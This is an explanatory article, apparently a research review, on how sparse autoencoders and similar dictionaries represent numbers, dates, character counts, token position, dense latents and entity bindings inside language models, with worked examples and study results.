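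The results differ mainly because the probes make different assumptions. If a probe places numbers on a circle with 2,000 positions, neighbouring numbers are 0.18 degrees apart, so a tiny error gives the wrong answer. A straight-line probe has a similar problem. A probe that combines readings at many periods can identify a number exactly, even when each reading is quite rough.

The digit circles and the helix are also more similar than they seem, because a tens-digit probe could work just by reading the helix. A number with tens digit *t* and units digit *u* sits at 36*t* + 3.6*u* degrees on the helix's period-100 circle. If the probe turns that circle back by 16.2 degrees, every number falls within 16.2 degrees of the right position for its tens digit. That is close enough, since rounding to the nearest of ten positions tolerates errors of up to 18 degrees. *The Shape of Addition* describes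 another mixture of the two, in which a model adding several numbers stores distinct digits along with a carry signal that varies continuously.

These patterns also appear outside sums. *Unravelling the Mechanisms of Manipulating Numbers in Language Models* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) applied the same kind of probe to the hidden layers of six models as they processed word problems, dates, medical codes and recipes. In most cases the probe identified the number more than 90% of the time, though it did worse in some first and last layers.

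OLMo 2 32B is an exception. Kadlčík and colleagues found little of the usual wave pattern in its embeddings, and their probe did poorly on them. Yet the model got only 0.05% of their addition problems wrong. A model can evidently be very good at arithmetic while storing numbers in a form that the best available probe wasn't built to read.

### When a repeating pattern is not enough

A repeating pattern in the activations doesn't guarantee that a probe can read the corresponding remainder. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found strong signals at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every language model examined. The same signals appeared in a count of how often each number occurs in the training text.

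They then trained several types of small model on the same text and tested whether a linear probe could read a number's last digit from its embedding. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, the transformer scored 85. An LSTM, an older kind of language model, scored no better than guessing, although its period-10 signal was stronger than the transformer's.

A simple code, of a type that Fu and colleagues use in a proof, shows how this can happen. Suppose a model stores each number as the sum of its last digit and the number of complete tens in it. The numbers 3, 12, 21 and 30 are then all stored as 3, so no probe can recover their last digits. But the average code for numbers ending in 4 is one higher than for numbers ending in 3, which produces a pattern that repeats every ten numbers. The codes for numbers with the same last digit vary so much that they obscure this pattern.

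Fu and colleagues prove that a periodic signal is necessary but not sufficient for a linear probe to read a number's remainder. In the large pretrained models they tested, probes read the remainders for periods 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly. An auditor who finds a periodic signal in a new model still has to train a probe to learn whether the remainder is readable.

### Circles for days and months

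Dates have a similar structure. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) looked for features that need more than one dimension. They first had to define such a feature, because one that seems to need two dimensions might just be two simpler features side by side.

They call a feature reducible if, after some rotation and shift of its coordinates, it separates into two lower-dimensional parts *a* and *b* that meet at least one of these conditions:

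- *a* and *b* are statistically independent, so that knowing one says nothing about the other.
- The feature's values fall into two groups that don't overlap, and *b* is always zero in one of them.

A "location" feature made of latitude and longitude is reducible because the two are roughly independent. A "breed of dog" feature with a separate direction for each breed is also reducible, because only one breed's direction is active at a time. A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift can split it into parts that are independent or parts that are never active together.

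A smooth circle is irreducible. Knowing a point's horizontal position leaves at most two possible vertical positions, so the two coordinates aren't independent, and rotating the circle doesn't change this. A straight line also meets a circle in at most two points, so no sizeable group of points can have one coordinate fixed at zero. Real activations fit these definitions only approximately, so Engels and colleagues score how closely each feature fits them.

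"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" used sparse dictionaries to search GPT-2 and Mistral 7B for features that span more than one dimension. It grouped latents with similar directions, then rebuilt the activations from one group at a time. In some groups, the days of the week or the months of the year formed a circle in order. In one GPT-2 group, the years of the 20th century did too. Points also varied in their distance from the centre, apparently with the strength of the feature.

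Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles. Engels and colleagues gave them questions such as "Two days from Monday is" and moved the starting day to another point on its circle. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation vector. Mistral also places the very early hours of a day closer to the previous day on the circle, and the very late hours closer to the next day. Researchers call such circles manifolds, meaning curves or surfaces along which a quantity varies smoothly.

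However, at least one model, Llama-3.1-8B, seems to do arithmetic on months using ordinary numbers rather than the circle of months. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked it questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 into February. The addition uses periods such as 2, 5 and 10, as it does for other numbers, rather than 12.

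This fits the earlier experiments, since moving August along the circle of months would also change the 8 that the model passes on. Part of the causal evidence is incomplete, because Goodfire had to make the number circles many times larger than normal to steer the answer. But if this explanation is right, an auditor could see latents for "August" and "February" and miss the addition that connects them.

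### A worked example with ten digits

Suppose a model places the ten possible last digits of a number in order around a circle of radius 1, 36 degrees apart, starting with 0 at 0 degrees. A dictionary has five latents for this circle, and only one can be active at a time. Each latent points midway between two neighbouring digits, the first at 18 degrees, between 0 and 1, and the next at 90 degrees, between 2 and 3.

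The first latent best approximates the digit 0 with an activation of cos 18°, or about 0.95. The digit 1 is also 18 degrees from that latent, on the other side, so it gets the same activation and the same reconstruction. In both cases the squared error is sin² 18°, or about 9.5% of the vector's squared length.

The two errors point in opposite directions and contain all the information that distinguishes 0 from 1. So although the dictionary explains 90.5% of the variance on this circle, it loses the difference between the two digits in every pair, and no probe could recover that difference from the reconstructions.

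Now suppose the dictionary has only four latents, pointing at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, but two can be active at once. The digit 3 sits at 108 degrees, or (−0.31, 0.95). Turning on the latent at 180 degrees with strength 0.31 and the latent at 90 degrees with strength 0.95 reproduces it exactly. The same method works for every digit, so using fewer latents no longer causes any reconstruction error.

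The information is still hard to see. The latent at 0 degrees is active on numbers ending in 8, 9, 0, 1 or 2, a set that is hard to label. The digits 1 and 2 activate the same two latents, and only the strengths differ (0.81 and 0.59 for 1, 0.31 and 0.95 for 2). An auditor who records only which latents are active can't distinguish 1 from 2.

*Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) makes a general version of this point for a simple linear autoencoder. Rotating its directions together leaves every reconstruction unchanged but can spread information from one latent across several. Good reconstruction is therefore not evidence that individual latents are meaningful.

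The table adds a third dictionary, with one latent for each digit.

| Latents on the circle | Active at once | Average sum of activations | Squared error | What the active latents show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, between digits | 1 | 0.95 | 9.5% | a pair of digits |
| 4, at right angles | 1 or 2 | 1.26 | 0 | a range of digits, or the exact digit if strengths are included |
| 10, one per digit | 1 | 1.00 | 0 | the exact digit |

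If the sparsity penalty on the sum of activations is strong enough, the inexact five-latent dictionary has a lower training loss than the exact four-latent one. The ten-latent dictionary is easy to read and has a lower sum of activations than the four-latent one, but it uses ten latents for a circle that needs only four.

### Capture, shattering and dilution

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways a dictionary can represent a manifold. In *capture*, a small fixed set of latents acts as coordinates for the whole manifold, much like the four latents in the example. In *shattering*, each latent covers its own stretch, as in the ten-latent dictionary. In *dilution*, several latents are active at each point, and this set changes gradually along the manifold, with a lot of overlap. Shattering and dilution are both forms of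 *tiling*, in which many latents cover the manifold and each is active on one part of it.

Bhalla and colleagues prove a condition under which capture is guaranteed. Suppose the manifold lies in a flat space of *k* dimensions, and some *k* latents span exactly that space. Let μ be the largest overlap between any two latents in the dictionary, measured as the absolute cosine of the angle between their directions. If the reconstruction error is small and

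μ < 1/(2*k* − 1)

then an idealised search for a sparse combination will reconstruct the manifold almost entirely from those *k* latents. A circle has *k* = 2, so μ must be below 1/3, which means that every pair of latents in the dictionary must be at least about 70 degrees apart.

Meeting the condition is enough to capture a circle, but a dictionary that fails it might still capture one. The proof allows negative amounts of a latent, so it needs only two latents for a circle, while the digit example used four. The proof also doesn't cover the quick encoder that a real SAE uses to choose its latents, so the result is more useful for explaining what helps a dictionary capture such shapes than for checking a real one.

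Bhalla and colleagues found all three outcomes in artificial data with known manifolds. They mixed circles, spheres, helices and other shapes, four at a time, and trained TopK SAEs with different numbers of active latents. Too few active latents led to shattering, too many led to dilution, and an intermediate number captured the manifolds best. So an auditor can't assume that allowing more active latents will make a manifold easier to read, even if it reduces reconstruction error.

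They then trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B: the standard type with a sparsity penalty, TopK, JumpReLU, BatchTopK (which shares a budget of active latents across many tokens) and Matryoshka (which trains nested dictionaries of increasing size). The dictionaries had 32,768 or 65,536 latents. The manifolds included days, years, ages, temperatures and colours.

Bhalla and colleagues added the most useful latents for each manifold one at a time and measured how much of the manifold's variation they could reconstruct. With capture, the reconstruction would level off once there were as many latents as dimensions the manifold occupies. Averaged over manifolds and SAE types, it levelled off well beyond that point. The latents covered overlapping pieces of each manifold, which Bhalla and colleagues classify as dilution.

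Bhalla and colleagues plotted how strongly the ten most important latents in each dictionary responded to different years, producing what neuroscientists call tuning curves. Most of the dictionaries had some latents that peaked every ten years, following the last digit of the year, and others that carried information about the decade. To recognise 1987, an auditor might have to combine a latent for years ending in 7 with one for the 1980s.

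A latent's label can be accurate but reveal little about the larger structure the latent belongs to. In *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, Goodfire describes a latent labelled "Cold weather and its effects" at one end of the temperature manifold and another for extreme heat at the other end. Neither label indicates that the model represents temperature on a continuous scale. But when Bhalla and colleagues moved Llama's activations along such scales, its word choices changed smoothly.

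Dilution is the hardest of the three outcomes to interpret because it mixes the activation patterns of the other two. The relevant latents are active together in capture and rarely together in shattering, and researchers can use either pattern to group them. Separately trained dictionaries also divide the same manifold among different latents, although the groups preserve much the same shape. Labels from one dictionary may therefore describe the latents in another poorly.

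### Can tiling crowd out rarer concepts?

Latents that cover a common manifold aren't available for other concepts. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, ask whether this could prevent very large dictionaries from finding rare concepts. Their question extends the earlier arithmetic, in which a second latent for a common concept reduced the average error more than a first latent for a rare one.

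They treat training as a problem of dividing *N* latents among features. If feature *i* appears on a fraction *pᵢ* of tokens and gets *nᵢ* latents, the total loss is

*p*₁*L*₁(*n*₁) + *p*₂*L*₂(*n*₂) + …

where *Lᵢ* is the loss, including the sparsity penalty, on tokens where feature *i* appears. For a simple on-or-off feature, the first latent removes nearly all the loss it can and further latents are useless. For a manifold, the loss might keep falling slowly as the tiles get finer.

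Michaud and colleagues assume that the frequency of the *i*th most common feature is proportional to *i*^−(1+α), and that the loss on a manifold with *n* latents is proportional to *n*^−β. A large α means that features quickly become rare, and a small β means that extra tiles keep being useful for a long time. If β is larger than α, the number of features discovered grows in proportion to the number of latents. If β is smaller, it grows only as

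*N*^((1+β)/(1+α))

For example, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, a dictionary ten times larger would find only about five times as many features. In a simulation with only one manifold, a common one, a dictionary of 100 million latents found only 3 million features when β was far below α.

The shape of the manifolds partly determines which side of this line real dictionaries fall on. When Michaud and colleagues trained small SAEs on points from a circle of fixed radius, extra latents kept reducing the loss slightly until there were dozens. For some higher-dimensional spheres, the loss kept falling up to at least 10,000 latents. But when the points' distance from the centre also varied, adding latents stopped helping at about two per dimension. A circle would then use four, probably one for each direction along two axes, as in the digit example.

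GPT-2's representations of days and months vary in their distance from the centre, which is a good reason to doubt the worst case. But Bhalla and colleagues found that real dictionaries used more latents than the manifolds had dimensions, which is some evidence for it. Their result shows tiling happens, but not that it uses up a large share of a dictionary.

Michaud and colleagues also looked for signs of fine tiling in the Gemma Scope dictionaries. Very fine tiles should have almost identical directions, but few latents had such close neighbours. In some dictionaries, between 10 and 100 latents had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with their nearest neighbour. They examined one of these dictionaries and found that all of those neighbours were dead. Many of the latents that still worked were active on single digits or letters, so tiles may have started to form on a manifold of digits during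 training before some of them died.

This check would miss coarser tiling. A similarity of 0.97 corresponds to an angle of about 14 degrees, so evenly spaced neighbours reach that similarity only if there are at least 26 latents around the circle. In the ten-latent example, neighbours are 36 degrees apart and their similarity is only 0.81. Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real dictionaries are in the bad regime, and they don't have reliable values for α or β.

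### How much of a number survives?

Dictionaries seem mostly to split numbers and dates across latents rather than lose them. The best evidence comes from activations rebuilt using only a dictionary's latents. Engels and colleagues found circles in such reconstructions from GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, so the order of the days and months must have survived. Bhalla and colleagues also found that their dictionaries kept the general shape of the manifolds they studied.

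The evidence that dictionaries lose exact values is much less direct. The made-up five-latent example shows that a dictionary can keep a rough value and lose the exact one. There is some reason to expect this in real models. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the circles in GPT-J's number helix get larger as their periods get longer. The period-2 circle, which best separates a number from its neighbours, is the smallest, so representing it would reduce a dictionary's error the least. But the latents that follow the last digit of a year show that dictionaries can keep some fine detail.

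None of these studies compares number probes on the original activations with number probes on the reconstructions, which would be the most direct test of whether information is lost. The dictionaries that Bhalla and colleagues analysed left up to 15% of the overall variance unexplained, but that figure doesn't measure how often they fail to distinguish 1987 from 1988. The dictionary results also come from only a few models, the largest with 8 billion parameters.

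## What happens to position and other signals that are nearly always on?

Most concepts are absent from most text, but every token has a position. Position therefore violates the assumption behind sparse dictionaries that each concept is rarely active, so training discourages a single latent that represents position in general.

The learned offset **c** can hold any part of such a signal that never changes, so only the part that varies needs latents. Real dictionaries represent the varying part both with many latents that are each active over a short range of positions and with a few latents that are active on a large share of all tokens.

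### Positional latents in GPT-2

GPT-2 small stores position in an unusually simple way. Before the first layer, it adds together one vector for the token and one for the token's place in the text:

**x** = **t**(token) + **p**(position)

Researchers can therefore compute every possible input to a dictionary at this point by pairing each token in the vocabulary with each position. One such dictionary, trained on passages of 128 tokens, has 24,576 latents. Only about 50 of them respond mainly to position, and most of these are active over a range of neighbouring positions. Neighbouring positions have almost the same vector, so a separate latent for each would gain little.

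This tiling fails beyond position 128. The reconstructions there are worse than random vectors of similar length. Latents for early positions turn on again, and so do latents unrelated to position. For example, a latent for arrows such as "->" activates on the word fragment "leep", so an auditor reading its label would think the text contained an arrow.

Many newer models use rotary encodings instead of adding a position vector. These encodings rotate vectors inside the attention step by an angle that depends on position. Dictionaries for Pythia, which uses rotary encodings, don't seem to fail in the same way on long texts.

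A model that starts with position vectors can also store position elsewhere. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) describes attention heads that write a second copy of the position signal into directions the original vectors don't occupy. Like the original, this copy is a smooth two-dimensional curve. Removing only the copy raised the model's prediction loss by 0.0117 nats, 38 times as much as the control removals did.

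### Counting characters in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Models also track positions that aren't measured in tokens. In text with a fixed line width, such as old emails, a model has to predict where each line ends. Its input doesn't include the length of each token in characters, so it has to count the characters since the last line break, compare the count with the width of earlier lines, and work out whether the next word fits.

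In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks. They rewrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line of a text, Haiku predicted the breaks in the right places with high probability.

The researchers averaged Haiku's layer 2 activation vectors for each character count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages formed a twisting curve rather than a straight line, and six directions captured 95% of the variance among them. A linear probe on the activation vectors after layer 1 still explained 98.5% of the variance in the count.

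Because the curve bends through several dimensions, it separates neighbouring counts while keeping their vectors at similar lengths. On a straight line, 150 counts would either be too close together to distinguish or need some vectors to be far longer than others.

The researchers' dictionary was a 10-million-latent crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that covers several layers at once. They averaged each latent's activation at each character count and found ten latents whose activity rose and fell smoothly as the count increased. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, and the ranges widened at higher counts.

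Two or three of these latents are active at a time, and their relative strengths show where the count lies between them. When the researchers rebuilt the activation vectors from these ten latents alone, the averages for the 150 counts closely followed the original curve, with slight kinks near each latent's direction.

Gurnee and colleagues then tested whether Haiku uses the curve. Removing its six dimensions had a large effect on predictions only where the next token was a line break. They also changed the count directly in a text whose current line had reached 42 characters. If **m**(*c*) is the average vector for count *c*, the new activation vector is

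**a**′ = **a** − **m**(42) + **m**(*c*)

Making this change at three early layers, and only within the six dimensions, was enough to change whether Haiku broke the line.

They also found that certain attention heads then rotate the curve so that each count lines up with a line width slightly larger than itself. These heads attend strongly to the previous line break when the line is nearly full. Several heads do this with different offsets, and together their outputs give the number of characters left in the line. Near the end of the model, this number and the length of the next word are represented in almost perpendicular directions, so a single flat boundary separates words that fit from words that don't.

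The researchers used this explanation to find a way to make the model fail. Some of the counting heads also attend to the string "@@", which marks positions in listings of code changes. Inserting "@@" into ordinary prose diverted these heads' attention and disrupted the model's prediction of the line break.

### The complexity tax

The Haiku study is the strongest counterexample to the claim that dictionaries can't show position. The latents also led the researchers to the mechanism. They had started with probes and made little progress, partly because they looked for the wrong quantities, such as a mixture of token position and line width. This supports Peng and colleagues' argument that dictionaries can reveal concepts nobody thought to look for.

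However, the latents were hard to interpret at first. Dozens seemed vaguely related to line breaks, and reading the passages that activated them didn't show how they differed. The researchers understood them only after testing them on text with controlled line widths. An auditor who didn't suspect that the model was counting characters might have seen only a group of latents with similar labels.

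Gurnee and colleagues use the term "complexity tax" for the added complexity of describing a simple structure as many latents and connections. Such a description can be true, but they warn that it leaves people understanding the model "in a needlessly complicated way". Describing the count as a curve that attention heads rotate is much simpler. But they could draw that curve only because they knew which quantity to measure along it, and they have no general method for finding such curves automatically.

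In the same study, dictionaries of different sizes divided the character count into very similar ranges. This is evidence, in this case, against the worry that larger dictionaries would divide a manifold into ever smaller pieces. There was still some splitting, with three latents covering about 20 to 45 characters: one for lines of any width, one mainly for long lines and one mainly for nearly full lines.

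### Position latents and labels in open models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeated parts of this work on models with public weights. It wrapped 1,000 documents at 150 characters and checked whether each model predicted the line breaks. Gemma-2-9B predicted 78% of them correctly and Pythia-410m 64%, but GPT-2 XL, which is larger than Pythia-410m, predicted only 20%. T-Tech suggests that the training text matters more than model size.

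The models that did well had smooth curves like Haiku's. A linear probe explained 87% of the variance in character position in Gemma-2-9B and 79% in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 36% in GPT-2. Public dictionaries for Gemma and Llama also contained latents most active at particular positions, such as a Llama latent that peaked about 62 characters into a line. The peaks of the top 20 latents covered almost the whole line.

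T-Tech compared these latents with their automatic labels and found that the labels often sounded plausible but missed the latents' role in tracking position. The page gives no count. Words 62 characters into their lines may have nothing else in common, so a labelling model is likely to describe some accidental similarity instead.

T-Tech also reports that the directions of the most position-sensitive latents cover most of the curve in Gemma and Llama. But it projected the original activation vectors onto those directions, so the result doesn't establish that the latents' activations preserve the count. The probe evidence is also correlational, unlike the evidence from interventions on Haiku.

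The curve also appears at different depths in different models. Haiku forms it in the first few layers, while T-Tech's probes worked best between layers 3 and 18. In Gemma 3 4B, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found a clear spiral only around layers 18 to 22, although the same set of directions had a stronger causal effect in layers 0 to 5. An auditor who chose a layer because the curve looked clear there could miss the layers where it has the strongest effect.

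### Are dense latents a training mistake?

With tiling, each latent is active fairly rarely. Other latents are active so often that researchers suspected they were by-products of training. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested this on dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. They call a latent dense if it is active on more than 10% of tokens.

The researchers removed the directions spanned by layer 25's dense latents from the model's activations, then trained a new SAE on what was left. It learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the directions spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents, the new SAE still learned many dense ones. This suggests that dense latents reflect something in the model's activations, because training would otherwise have produced them in both cases. The result was the same for dictionaries with 16,384 and 32,768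 latents, and longer training didn't reduce the number of dense latents.

This is good evidence that dense latents reflect something in the model's activations, but it doesn't show that each one matches a single signal the model uses. Dense latents are often active together, so training for sparsity does little to favor one set of directions over a rotated or mixed version. Sun and colleagues also suspect that some dense latents are noisy combinations of rarer concepts.

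Most dense latents come in pairs with opposite directions. To measure this, Sun and colleagues multiplied the cosine similarity between two latents' encoder directions by the cosine similarity between their decoder directions. The product is close to 1 when the two encoder directions are nearly opposite and the two decoder directions are too. Most latents active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9 with another latent.

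The pairs arise because a latent's activation can't be negative. Suppose a signal along one direction has the value 0 on 40% of tokens, 4 on 30% and 10 on 30%. With an offset of 0, one latent can represent the signal, with an average activation of 0.3 × 4 + 0.3 × 10 = 4.2. With an offset of 4, one latent has activation 6 when the signal is 10, and a second latent, pointing the opposite way, has activation 4 when the signal is 0. Their combined average activation is 0.3 × 6 + 0.4 × 4 = 3.4, so the pair has a lower sparsity penalty than the single latent.

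*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) proves a general version for an idealised SAE with a small sparsity penalty. If a one-dimensional signal is at its minimum on more than half of tokens, one latent is best. Otherwise, two latents pointing in opposite directions are best, and the ideal offset is the signal's median. Neither latent is then active on more than half of tokens, as Sun and colleagues observed.

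Dense latents can therefore reflect real signals even though the dictionary causes them to come in pairs. An auditor can easily misread such a pair. In the example, the signal is above its minimum on 60% of tokens, but the latents are active on only 30% and 40%. When both latents are off, the signal is still present, at its middle value.

### What dense latents carry

Sun and colleagues sorted dense latents into six classes, using a separate test for each. They explained fewer than half of the dense latents.

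| Class | What the latents respond to | Where they appear in Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the text, paragraph or sentence | All layers for the text, mostly before layer 10 for paragraphs and sentences |
| Context binding | The current topic or entity, which differs between texts | Middle layers |
| Output entropy | How uncertain the model is about the next token | Last layers |
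| Letters | The first letter of the next token | Final layer |
| Parts of speech | Whether a token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb | Early layers |
| Principal component | The direction along which activations vary most | Many layers |

To identify positional latents, the researchers measured how well each latent's direction tracked the number of tokens since the last full stop, the last line break or the start of the text. They counted a latent as positional if the rank correlation was stronger than 0.4. This threshold is fairly low, so some of these latents may also carry a good deal of other information. But the paragraph latents they examined did not respond to line breaks added purely for formatting, which suggests that these latents track real paragraphs.

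The entropy latents affect token probabilities indirectly. Just before choosing a token, the model rescales its activation vector to a standard length. Some directions make up much of the vector's length but have almost no direct effect on which token comes next. If the model adds length along one of them, rescaling shrinks everything else, and the token probabilities become more even, which means their entropy is higher.

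When Sun and colleagues removed one such pair of latents, the model became more certain about the next token. The effect was much smaller when they kept the rescaling factor fixed, as this explanation predicts. At layer 25, latents aligned with these directions made up 40% of all dense latents, though some had little effect on entropy. The usual labels for these latents are useless, because the passages that activate them have no clear pattern and the tokens they promote are mostly obscure fragments.

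The letter latents are easier to interpret. One is active on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affects most start with R. The layer 25 dictionary has 21 letter latents, about a fifth of its dense latents, which implies roughly 105 dense latents in total. These make up under 1% of the dictionary, but each is active on at least a tenth of tokens, so an average token has more than ten of them active.

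At a typical layer, only one opposite pair of dense latents fit the simplest explanation, that they reconstruct the directions along which activations vary most. Whether a token was a noun, verb, adjective or adverb predicted when many early latents were active, with a score of about 0.8, where guessing would score 0.5.

### Latents whose meaning changes between texts

Context-binding latents are hard to give fixed labels because they can track different things in different passages. They stay active over long stretches of text and often switch off when the topic changes. At layer 12, a pair of opposite latents separated facts about a casino from its owners' search for a buyer in one passage, and healthcare from a press conference in another.

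Sun and colleagues tested whether these latents affect what the model writes. They gave Gemma 2 2B a text of at least 400 tokens and collected the passages in it that activated each latent of a pair. The model then continued the text three times, once normally and once with its activations pushed towards each of the two latents. Another language model judged which latent's passages each continuation resembled, or marked it as unclear.

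In several of the best pairs, when pushing changed the judgement, the change was in the intended direction more than three quarters of the time. For the 11 highest-scoring pairs, the judge found only 2–5% of cases unclear. That share rose to 53–80% when the judge saw example passages from other texts.

They also asked a language model to describe one of these latents directly. It produced specific descriptions, such as "References to the Beautiful Creatures book series", when the passages came from a single text, and vague ones, such as "Lists or enumerations of related items or concepts", when they came from different texts.

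One interpretation is that the latents work like "the former" and "the latter", whose meaning depends on the surrounding text. If so, a latent can affect the model's output in a specific way even though no single label is correct for it in every text. An auditor would need to work out what it stands for in each transcript from where it is active there.

The evidence could have other explanations. Descriptions of any latent can become too specific when all the examples come from one text, and these latents may have a stable but very abstract meaning that the judge missed. The experiment also doesn't show how a model records which attribute belongs to which entity, a harder problem than following the current topic. Some newer dictionaries are built for signals that change slowly through a text and might represent the current topic better.

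### How a few huge values distort a dictionary

The massive activations that create Delisle and Tan's dominant directions are rare, occurring on about 1.4% of tokens in GPT-2 and about 1.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B, but they affect many of the latents that an auditor is likely to examine. Earlier research links them to attention sinks, which are tokens that attract much of a model's attention regardless of their content.

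Delisle and Tan trained several dictionaries on the same model, changing only the random starting point, and ranked each dictionary's latents by how much removing them damaged the model's predictions. In GPT-2, the latents that seemed most important were less reproducible than average. About 47 of the top 50 had no close match in another run, compared with an expected figure of about 27 for 50 latents chosen at random.

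Different training runs of a TopK dictionary can represent the same large value with different combinations of latents, because many combinations reconstruct it equally well. Suppose the value is 10 along a dominant direction. One latent pointing in that direction can represent it exactly with an activation of 10. So can two latents that point 60 degrees to either side of it, if each has an activation of 10. Each contributes 5 along the dominant direction, and their sideways parts cancel. The total activation is then 20 instead of 10, but a TopK dictionary doesn't penalise the difference.

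Removing one of those two latents leaves a vector with 5 along the dominant direction and about 8.7 sideways, where the sideways part should be zero. Most of the damage comes from upsetting this cancellation, which makes the latent look more important than it is. In four models, removing only the sideways parts of the top latents caused 88–100% as much damage as removing the whole latents.

Delisle and Tan found between 38 and 106 of these partly aligned latents in each dictionary. On tokens with huge activations in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, about 63 of the 64 active latents were at least slightly aligned with the dominant direction, leaving little room for the rest of the token's content.

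They therefore removed the dominant direction before training and added it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In Qwen, the share of top latents with a match in another run rose from 6% to 99.5%, and using the reconstructions increased the model's prediction loss by 44% less than before. On the tokens with huge activations, the squared error outside the dominant direction fell by 88%.

An auditor with an existing dictionary can get much of the improvement in the ranking by excluding latents even slightly aligned with the dominant direction. In GPT-2, this raised the share of matched top latents from 5.5% to 77.5%. It also helped in a test on Pythia-1.4B, where five latents were edited to make the model switch between "is" and "are". The edits worked in 32% of cases when the latents were chosen with the corrected ranking and in none when they were chosen with the original.

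The problem depends on the model and the type of dictionary. Gemma 2 models have less dominant directions, and their top latents were already mostly reproducible. The standard SAE, which penalises the sum of activations, also avoided the problem, because the two-latent solution above has a sum of 20 instead of 10.

### Which signals are split, dense or lost?

Dictionaries split character counts and GPT-2's token positions across latents that each cover a range. In Gemma, dense latents represent the distance from the start of a text or sentence, output entropy, next letters, parts of speech and the current topic. When massive activations cause a dominant direction, the affected dictionaries reconstruct it almost perfectly but split it among many unstable latents. They lose some of the other content on tokens with massive activations, because they use nearly all their active latents there for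 the huge value.

None of these language-model studies measures how much exact position is lost in the reconstructions, which would require comparing probes on them with probes on the original activations. Haiku's count is itself imprecise, since probes trained to read the exact count were off by about five characters. The dictionary may therefore not be the cause of an imprecise count in the reconstruction.

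The closest test comes from image models. *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (Mannes, Maturi and colleagues, 2026) studied models that divide an image into 196 patches. In four models that add a position vector to each patch, about 20 of a dictionary's 3,840 latents tiled the rows and columns. In the main example, a probe identified a patch's exact position 99.7% of the time from the original activations and 99.1% of the time from reconstructions with a random set of latents removed. The dictionary had therefore kept almost all the position information the probe used.

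Removing the positional latents reduced the probe's accuracy to 22.9%, but adding the reconstruction error back raised it to between 57% and 93%, depending on the model. The error therefore contained a good deal of positional information that was also available from the latents. If the same is true of language models, an auditor who turns off every positional latent but leaves the error in place won't have removed positional information from the model.

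Rotary encodings make this harder still. In one image model that used them, replacing the activations with a dictionary's reconstructions noticeably changed how closely the similarity between patches tracked the distance between them. Mannes and colleagues considered the dictionary unreliable there and edited the rotations directly. When they switched the rotations off in the first six layers and restored them in the last six, the models recovered 50–71% of the spatial structure they had lost. Removing position at one layer may therefore work only temporarily, because later attention layers can recompute it.

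## Why is it hard to see who is bound to what?

A model that reads "Alice lives in Paris, Bob lives in London" already knows a lot about Paris and London from training. Alice and Bob are arbitrary names, so at first it has only the names themselves. It also needs a record that Alice goes with Paris and Bob with London, which is called the binding. Sparse dictionaries have more trouble with the binding than with the other information.

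A dictionary often isolates a famous entity in one latent, like the Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet or the latent for references to London in Llama-3.1-8B. It could also isolate a common first name, though a rare name is less likely to have its own latent. Neither kind of latent shows the binding, which exists only in this text, since another text might put Alice in London.

### Counting the latents

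Suppose any of 1,000 people can live in any of 1,000 cities. A dictionary needs 2,000 latents to represent each person and city separately, but a million to have a latent for every pair, such as "Alice in Paris".

The 2,000 latents don't show who lives where. If Alice and Bob traded homes, the same four latents would be on. With ten people in ten cities, the same 20 latents fit more than 3.6 million arrangements.

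A million latents, one for each pair, would remove the ambiguity, but each would almost never be active. If every pairing is equally common, "Alice in Paris" is 1,000 times rarer than "Alice". A latent for that pair would then reduce the average error only 1/1,000 as much as a latent for an equally strong signal that appears whenever Alice does.

Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, surveyed ways a network could combine features into relationships, and asked what each would do to a dictionary. In one of them, the network transforms the two members of a pair differently before adding them:

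**r** = *A***x** + *B***y**

If **x** is the visitor and **y** is the host, "Alice visits Bob" and "Bob visits Alice" get different vectors. A dictionary trained on such vectors would probably learn one latent for Alice as visitor and another for Alice as host. Wattenberg and Viégas call these duplicates echo features.

They also warned that a search for meaningful directions might systematically miss relational information, which they called "dark matter". They presented both as possibilities that researchers should test. Engels and colleagues later used "dark matter" to mean everything a dictionary leaves unexplained.

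Transforming and adding still fails to record which items belong together when one vector holds two facts of the same kind. The sum of "resident Alice", "resident Bob", "city Paris" and "city London" is the same whether Alice lives in Paris and Bob in London or the other way around.

### Multiplying instead of adding

In 1990 Paul Smolensky proposed a scheme, the tensor product representation, that does keep such facts apart. It divides a structure into fillers, which are its contents, and roles, which are the places those contents can occupy. In the running example, the fillers could be the cities and the roles "Alice's home" and "Bob's home". Each filler and each role has its own vector, and the activation vector is

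**h** = *W*(**f**₁ ⊗ **r**₁ + **f**₂ ⊗ **r**₂ + …) + **b**

The symbol ⊗ stands for the tensor product, which multiplies every number in **f** by every number in **r** and arranges the results in a table. *W* turns the sum of these tables into an activation vector, and **b** is a fixed offset.

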